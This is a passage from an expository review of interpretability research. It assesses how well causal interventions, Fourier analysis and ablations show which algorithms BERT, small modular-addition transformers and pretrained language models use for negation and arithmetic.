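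BERT did not initially use this algorithm. After training on SNLI alone, it correctly classified 94.4% of the MoNLI examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would have given 50%, so BERT was almost always giving the answer that would have been correct without the "not". SNLI had few examples from which BERT could learn how "not" changes the answer, since only 38 have a negation in both sentences. But adding another dataset with about 18,000 such examples made almost no difference.

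The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated examples and tested it on others with different swapped words. Its accuracy rose to 90.0%, and it still scored 90.5% on SNLI. BERT had never seen the test words swapped in a negated sentence, so this result is consistent with it having learned to reverse word relations in general. But the researchers considered this weak evidence about BERT's internal steps, so they looked for the stored word relation.

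### The first search for the word relation

The 36 locations they considered were the vectors in each of BERT's 12 layers for the two swapped words and for a marker at the start of the input. BERT's classifier computes its answer from this marker's final vector. Using a probe and a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, they could decode the word relation accurately and selectively from all but two locations, and the final answer from all but four. At the marker, the relation became decodable in the third layer and the answer only in the fifth, which suggested that the third and fourth layers might store the relation before BERT used it.

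The swaps led the researchers to a different location, the third layer at the swapped word in the second sentence. Trying every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken nearly 300 million swaps, so they tried a random sample at each and chose the location where the successes clustered most. They then ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

One of their examples shows what a successful swap requires. The base goes from saying that something is not true of trees to saying that it is not true of elms. The source goes from pugs to dogs without "not". Both are entailments, but the stored relation is reversed in the base and forward in the source. If the source's relation replaces the base's, the "not" in the base reverses it and the answer should be neutral. A location that stored only the final answer would fail this test, because swapping one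 entailment for another cannot produce neutral.

The match did not hold for the dataset as a whole. As in the later study of the logical tree, the researchers looked for sets of examples in which all the swaps worked. They found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up about 9% of the dataset. The match holds within each set but not necessarily between sets. The largest set involved only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so it covered a group of related meanings.

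Geiger and colleagues calculated that if each swap had a random 50% chance of succeeding, the expected number of sets with more than 20 members would be below one hundred-millionth, so chance alone clearly does not explain the result. But random success is an easy baseline to beat, because similar sentences produce similar activations, and their swaps would tend to succeed together whatever algorithm BERT used.

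The researchers concluded that BERT partially implements the algorithm, but said the match might be better than they could show. They had tested only one location thoroughly, and their search for large sets was only approximate. BERT might also store the relation in different places for different inputs, and whole vectors might be too coarse a unit.

### A perfect score at layer 9

In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues returned to the problem with DAS and a different copy of BERT, which had been trained on other inference data before MoNLI and solved MoNLI perfectly. The algorithm had two intermediate variables this time, one for the word relation and one for whether the sentences contained "not". They searched only the vector for the opening marker, which has 768 activations. Rotating every word's vector together would have required about 15 billion adjustable values.

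In the ninth layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 using 256 rotated coordinates for the word relation and another 256 for negation. With 64 coordinates each, the IIA was still 0.96. The best match using whole neurons scored about 0.5, so the variables were again spread across many neurons. The table gives the best result for each algorithm.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
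| Word relation and negation | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Word relation | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one swapped word | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

This looks like a complete success compared with sets covering 9% of the examples. However, it does not directly confirm the 2020 result, because the two studies examined different copies of BERT and found their matches in different layers and at different words.

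The paper also reports nine scores for a search through groups of neurons, but they are identical to the scores for the same search on the equality task. Two unrelated networks are unlikely to produce the same nine scores, so this is probably a copying error and the comparison is best ignored. The other scores, including the headline figure of 1.00, come from the examples used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The paper's appendix plots results for unseen examples.

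### Two words instead of a relation

More seriously, the rival algorithm did nearly as well. This rival, based on a word's identity, scored between 0.93 and 0.96 in the ninth layer, depending on the number of coordinates. In the equality task, the rival based on an object's identity scored about 0.5, while the correct algorithm scored 1.00. Each algorithm also had its own set of swaps, so a difference of a few points between them means little.

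The researchers therefore repeated the test that the equality network had passed. They trained another rotation inside the subspace for the word relation and looked for a smaller subspace that held one word's identity. This time the IIA was between 0.97 and 0.98. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" containing the two words' identities, rather than a representation of the relation between them.

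Such a subspace could score 1.00 because the later layers can work out the relation from the words. Suppose the base contains "plants" and "flowers" and the source contains "taxi" and "car". Moving both of the source's words into the base should have the same effect as moving the source's relation. The outputs are the same in every case, so swapping the whole subspace can't distinguish the two, however many swaps are made. Replacing one word at a time can, because a stored relation has no separate piece for each word.

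The same reasoning applies to any variable. A part that contains all the information the network later uses to compute a variable will pass the swaps for that variable, even if the network hasn't computed it yet. In the extreme case, one could get a perfect score by swapping the words in the input, without looking inside the network. A high IIA at a layer therefore shows that the information has reached that layer in a separable form, but not that the network has already carried out the step.

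"Identity" may also be too strong a word for what the smaller subspace holds. To keep the correct answers clear, the researchers always chose a replacement word that was more general or more specific than the word it would be paired with. The correct answer after a swap depended only on whether the replacement was the more general or the more specific word. The subspace must contain enough information about a word to determine this, but not necessarily enough to identify the word.

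So the 2023 study supports a more modest description than the original algorithm. In the ninth layer, BERT keeps information about the two words separate from information about negation, and later layers combine them in the way the algorithm predicts. BERT might do this by finding the word relation and reversing it, as the algorithm does, or it might go directly from the words and the negation to an answer without storing the relation. The eleventh-layer scores favour the algorithm slightly more, since with 256 coordinates the relation scored 1.00 and word identity 0.88. This could mean that BERT works out the word relation somewhere between the ninth and eleventh layers, but the researchers ran the splitting test only on the ninth.

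### What an average can hide

When the IIA is not close to 1, it is hard to tell from the average what has gone wrong. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) returned to looking for sets of examples within which the swaps work, and used the failures to improve the algorithm.

The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. The formula (A or C) and (B or C) always gives the same answer but has different intermediate variables, so the task is like the 2x + 2 example but more complicated. They began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. DAS matched this variable to a location in the seventh layer with an IIA of about 0.78, which is well above chance but far from perfect.

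They then connected every two inputs whose swaps worked in both directions and looked for densely connected groups. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps usually worked within a group and failed between them, as one would expect if the location held only C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so a location that holds C appears to hold the answer. If A, B and C are each true half of the time, such a location should have an IIA of about 0.81 on random pairs, which is close to what they found.

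They therefore added "A and B" to the algorithm as a variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the seventh layer. Repeating the procedure on a weaker match in the fifth layer separated A from B. The model evidently computes "A and B" and then combines it with C, a step that the other formula does not contain. The interventions thus distinguished two algorithms that give the same output for every input.

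The method also worked on a model that the researchers had not trained. Gemma 2, a language model from Google, read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the statement's position in the list and then retrieves the answer from that position. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of the pairs of inputs. The successes mostly involved the first three statements and the last, and the algorithm failed for those in the middle. The algorithm was therefore a good one for part of the list, which the average alone would not have shown.

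Li and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure still depends on the task and the candidate algorithm that researchers start with. It has also mostly dealt with one variable at a time, and they expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Negation in larger language models

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to negation in two more recent language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without fine-tuning them. Each model received one or more assumptions and a claim, and had to classify the claim as true, false or impossible to determine. For example, given the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false.

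The algorithm gives each sentence a polarity of +1 if it affirms an event and −1 if it denies one. It then looks for an assumption about the same event as the claim. If it finds one, it multiplies the two polarities, and the claim is true if the product is +1 and false if it is −1. If it finds none, it answers "cannot tell".

They designed their swaps to rule out other explanations. Suppose a subspace seems to hold the claim's polarity but really holds the final answer. If the base affirms the event in both sentences and the source denies it in both, each has the answer "true". Moving only the claim's polarity from the source to the base should make the base's two polarities disagree and change its answer to "false". Swapping a subspace that held the final answer would leave it at "true". Other swaps tested whether the subspace held the assumption's polarity instead, or the relation between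 the two polarities.

Doan and colleagues reported the lowest IIA across these controls, because a high average could hide a failed control. They also trained and tested the subspaces on separate events.

| Variable | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| Assumption's polarity | 70.2% | 68.3% |

These scores are lower than the 1.00 for BERT, but they come from a harder test and are easier to trust. They support a separate representation of the claim's polarity, especially in Qwen3-8B, and give weaker support for a separate representation of the assumption's polarity. The algorithm requires the assumption and the claim to describe exactly the same event, so it never uses a relation between words, such as a taxi being a car. The study therefore did not test whether these models compute such a relation and then reverse it, and the scores do not settle what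 happened in the monotonicity case.

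## Modular addition in small networks

Researchers found the best-known match between an algorithm and a trained network by reverse engineering, without starting from a candidate algorithm. The network was trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Several teams have since studied similar networks and disagree about how many different algorithms these networks use.

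### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They found that the network's algorithm places the numbers 0 to 112 at equal intervals around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Adding 113 is a full turn, which leads back to the same point on the circle, so numbers with the same remainder share a point.

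For a modulus P, the number a maps to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers go round the circle when counting from 0 to P. If P is prime, every frequency from 1 to P − 1 gives each number its own point. Frequencies k and P − k are mirror images, so a modulus of 113 has 56 distinct frequencies.

The network stores the position of a as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles, but multiplying them in the right combinations does:

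cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This last step is a weighted sum of the two values just computed, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c and the output weights can store them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of P, which means c is the correct answer.

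For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. The table gives the scores for all three frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
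| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any single frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but the best wrong answer still scores 0.62. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer at any frequency scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this, because each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, and an answer close to the correct one in one order is usually far from it in another. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

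### Evidence from the weights, neurons and ablations

The transformer had one layer, with 512 neurons after its attention heads. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies were sizeable in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them.

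The weights that turn neuron activations into scores had the same structure. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost the whole table of weights, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. The team measured the neurons' activity along the ten matching directions and found that each closely followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), the algorithm's intermediate variables, which explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. This is better evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because the directions come from the network's own output weights, so the network uses the activity along them to compute its scores.

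The activations of single neurons were also consistent with this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, including their products, explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

Finally, the team removed or replaced parts of the computation, which is called ablation. The table shows how this affected the network's loss. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

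| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights use | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network improved when the team deleted everything that the algorithm doesn't use, which suggests that the deleted parts were mostly noise. These ablations are strong evidence that the network uses the sines and cosines of a + b. They are weaker evidence about how it obtains them from a and b, which later researchers disagreed about.

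The algorithm also helped to explain grokking, a network's delayed success on examples it wasn't trained on. The network memorised its training examples early on but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies and found that they were improving well before accuracy on new pairs rose. The network built the algorithm gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, and then lost its memorised answers.

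### Why the task suited the search

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. Researchers can run the network on every possible input, so their results don't depend on the choice of test set. The mathematics of the task also suggests using the Fourier transform, which reduces a table with thousands of entries to a few large numbers. Without it, the same weights look like noise. Training helped too, because it included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushed the network to drop its memorised answers. Pretrained language models also encode numbers partly on circles, but researchers studying them have none of these advantages.

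Even so, much of the evidence fits more than one way of combining the two numbers. The network would have circles in its embedding and a few frequencies in its output weights whichever method it used to get from one to the other.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and described a second algorithm. They called it the Pizza because it works inside the circle rather than on its edge, and they called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock.

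The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The pair 8 and 10 also makes 6, and its midpoint lies in the direction of 9, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line determines the answer. The scores are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

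The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 1 if the two numbers are equal and close to 0 if they are on opposite sides of the circle, so the algorithm is weak on opposite pairs. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

The Clock multiplies coordinates. Attention can do this because it scales the vectors it copies by weights that depend on the input. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, absolute values are enough to double the midpoint's angle, which gives the angle of the sum.

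Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed at a constant. They measured how the scores changed when they slightly changed each number's vector. In the Pizza, the two effects should be the same because only the sum of the vectors matters. They also measured "distance irrelevance", which is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b. Finally, they removed all but three circles from each embedding.

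| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of responses to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the team kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The complete network avoids these errors because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others.

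The researchers then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention usually resembled the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what algorithms these networks used.

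### Two accounts of multiplying shuffles

A similar dispute arose over group multiplication, which includes modular addition. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a clock face or the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each operation a as a matrix ρ(a), in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by

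trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is correct, the matrix in brackets is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

Their main network had one hidden layer and combined shuffles of five cards. It used two of this group's several basic representations: a single number that records whether a shuffle is odd or even, and a set of four-by-four matrices. Together these accounted for almost the whole embedding and 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The team could also recover ρ(ab), the four-by-four matrix for the combined shuffle, almost exactly from the hidden neurons. The terms for this matrix made up only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that handled it, but deleting them raised the loss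 from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing.

Networks trained from different random starts used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks all used the same general algorithm but that its details were largely arbitrary.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and found a different algorithm. It uses cosets, which here are sets of shuffles with something in common, such as all those that move the fifth card to the first position.

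Suppose we want to know whether the fifth of five cards ends up first after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves the card to some position, and the second shuffle moves whichever card is in one particular position to the front. The fifth card ends up first exactly when these two positions are the same. A neuron can compare them by giving positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the second shuffle's value from the first's. If both shuffles give position 2, the neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0. If the first gives position 2 and the second gives position 4, it receives 2 − (−2) = 4, so the fifth card does not end up first. ReLU sets negative differences to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and final position, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

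Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. A subgroup is a set of shuffles in which doing any two in a row gives another shuffle in the set, such as all the shuffles that leave the fifth card in place. In more than 99.2% of the neurons, the shuffles' contributions varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all shuffles, and in most of these neurons they were almost constant within each coset. Deleting the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

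They also made changes whose effects the coset account predicts. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution should prevent matching values from cancelling, and it reduced accuracy to zero. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron then detects both kinds of mismatch, and the loss did fall. The last result is particularly good evidence for the coset account, since the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

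Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the single numbers for odd and even. They argued that a network using cosets would also produce most of the evidence for the matrix account. In the card example, writing the 25 answers in a five-by-five table, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives a matrix that represents the combined shuffle. The four-by-four matrices are the same table with a constant part removed. Researchers should therefore be able to read ρ(ab) from a network that only checks whether positions match, and deleting ρ(ab) should damage that network too. Both accounts include this intermediate value but differ on how the network computes it.

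In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two. They found that the networks contain small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For five cards, one set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle permutes them as it permutes the cards. This explains why the weights contain representations even though the neurons take only a few distinct values.

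Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. A poor explanation would give a low guarantee or save no time. The program ran three times faster than checking every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the five-card networks. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee. This is a demanding test, and their explanation is the best supported of the three.

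### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. Their algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, each remainder narrows the sum down to a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

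A neuron that responds to a wave can detect a coset. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, the wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers in a coset, which share the same remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, no wave repeats exactly within the 67 numbers, and the Chinese remainder theorem cannot split the problem into smaller moduli. But a wave of frequency 11 still peaks roughly every six numbers, and the neuron responds to the numbers near its peaks. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, each of several frequencies narrows the answer down to approximate cosets, and adding up the evidence gives the correct answer the highest score.

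They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network with n possible answers adds up m cosine waves whose frequencies are chosen at random. With a probability of at least q, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With 113 possible answers, four frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads by 10%. With a million possible answers, 12 frequencies are enough. This number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as does the largest possible number of factors in the exact theorem.

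To test this, they trained transformers and plain feed-forward networks with one to four layers, on both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies the networks learned did grow roughly logarithmically. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing neurons with such formulas usually left the networks' accuracy intact, although later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. With a modulus of 66, all types of network were more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, as one would expect from the abstract algorithm but not from the Clock and Pizza formulas.

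Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They learned every possible frequency instead of a logarithmic number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this. The researchers first expected networks to follow the exact theorem, then loosened it when they found that networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus. The looser version fits more networks partly because it rules out less. It doesn't specify how a network combines a and b within each frequency, so it can't be used to predict the effect of changing a value halfway through that step. They also extend the claim to shuffles based on Stander and colleagues' results, without testing any of the groups in between.

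### The shape of the neurons' inputs

Members of the same team later challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied groups of neurons that share a frequency and looked at their inputs before ReLU. Each neuron receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the whole group depend on only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and across all pairs of numbers they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four quantities and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock that had already multiplied the coordinates would produce a circle instead.

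Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs in transformers with constant attention and in those with ordinary attention, including two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Pizza and the Clock. In these networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the group they examined. The two types of transformer were similar in the same way across hundreds of further networks. Only networks that kept the two numbers' vectors separate at the input formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

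This is good evidence against Zhong and colleagues' claim that attention does the Clock's multiplication before the neurons receive their input. It is consistent with the original finding that the neurons' output contains cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), because the neurons can compute these from the disc. A shared disc does not explain why distance irrelevance was 0.17 in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks and 0.85 in the other. Two networks can have the same geometry at one layer and use it differently in the next, a limitation that also applies to representational similarity analysis.

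He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how neurons that receive only sums can produce the effect of multiplication. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention. After training, each neuron had a single frequency, its output wave had twice the phase of its input wave, and the phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly round the circle. The calculation is simplest if the neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. A neuron with phase φ then adds the following to the score of answer c:

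(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² cos(wc + 2φ)

Squaring the sum creates the product cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ), along with some unwanted terms. Averaging over evenly spread phases cancels most of those and leaves

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The first term is the score in the Fourier algorithm. The other two raise the scores of the wrong answers 2a and 2b, but only half as much, so the correct answer scores highest once the network adds up enough frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for ReLU. If a network's neurons have suitable waves with random phases, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as its width increases.

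He and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner depends on each frequency's strength and how well its input and output phases match at the random start. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on a single frequency, so training on this task doesn't always produce the single-frequency pattern. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the choice of representations in the more general group tasks as an open problem.

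### When two networks share an algorithm

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing networks at different levels of detail. The table shows how five descriptions apply to Zhong and colleagues' two types of transformer.

| Description | Do the two types match? |
|---|---|
| Gives the remainder of a + b | Yes |
| Uses several frequencies to narrow down the answer | Yes |
| Passes the same disc of midpoints to its neurons | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
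| Gives the correct answer a score that depends strongly on a − b | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Uses a particular set of frequencies | Not reliably, even between two networks of the same type |

All but the first of these concern the network's internal process or the scores behind its answer, so Marr's algorithmic level is too broad to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm. Causal models make the level of detail explicit. Removing an intermediate variable gives a less detailed algorithm, which more networks will match. If all of them are removed, every network that adds correctly matches. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm that has "the approximate coset of the answer" as a variable, but not another that also specifies how the network combines a and b.

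The choice of level still has testable consequences. Researchers can use the abstract algorithm to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus without knowing whether the network uses Clock or Pizza. They do need to know this if they plan to delete all but one circle, because it determines whether the network will then fail on numbers from opposite sides of the circle.

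## Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Unlike the small networks in the previous section, which learned only their one task, a pretrained language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. The parts that add may therefore be less tidy and may also serve other tasks. Researchers usually simplify the problem by choosing numbers that are single tokens, the chunks of text that the model processes. Llama 3 models, for example, have one token for each whole number from 0 to 999. The model then has to produce the whole answer at once, so any intermediate values must be in its activations.

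### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that the Fourier algorithm carries over to pretrained language models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly added 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J's activations for single numbers, they found strong waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The activations also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99 along the direction in which they varied most.

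They therefore described each number a by nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this combination of a line and four circles a helix, although an ordinary helix combines a line with only one circle. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit of a, while the line and the circle of period 100 give its size.

To add 36 and 59, the proposed algorithm adds their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°. Removing a full turn leaves 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the same addition gives 342°, the position of 95.

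To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with a first number other than a, then replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for a. The table shows how much each replacement raised the model's score for the answer a + b at its best layer.

| Replacement vector | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The model's real vector for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
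| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Strongest principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. But the helix did worse than principal components when the task was to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 or solve x − a = 0. The model may also represent numbers in other ways.

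The researchers then traced the computation through GPT-J's layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later feed-forward layers convert it into the answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved about three-quarters of that performance.

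This is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix, but the trigonometric step is still a hypothesis. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons turn two helices into one, and the Pizza algorithm shows there is more than one way to do it. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest this is because Llama's neurons are gated, meaning each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a fixed function, and multiplies the results.

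### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm. They swapped activations between problems to identify the components that most affected the answer. When they replaced all other activations in Llama 3 8B with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by its score for the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough for high performance.

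Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, to two equal numbers or to a certain remainder. Each rule favours many answers, but the rules together favour the correct one most. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron most overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule covers.

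Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the problems their rule covers, and generally by less on other problems. The researchers also found that removing neurons whose rules applied to a given problem hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules. In Pythia, removing the relevant neurons had this effect at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier algorithm.

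Whether this counts as arithmetic "without algorithms" depends partly on how the neurons are described. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such waves in the important neurons of GPT-J, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. The two accounts disagree more substantially about intermediate values. In the helix account, the model computes a + b in its middle layers and uses the result in later layers. A collection of narrow rules doesn't need this intermediate value, because each neuron can map a pattern in the inputs directly to a set of possible answers.

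### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement model to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, which are usually inactive and often easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced how the features affected one another on particular prompts.

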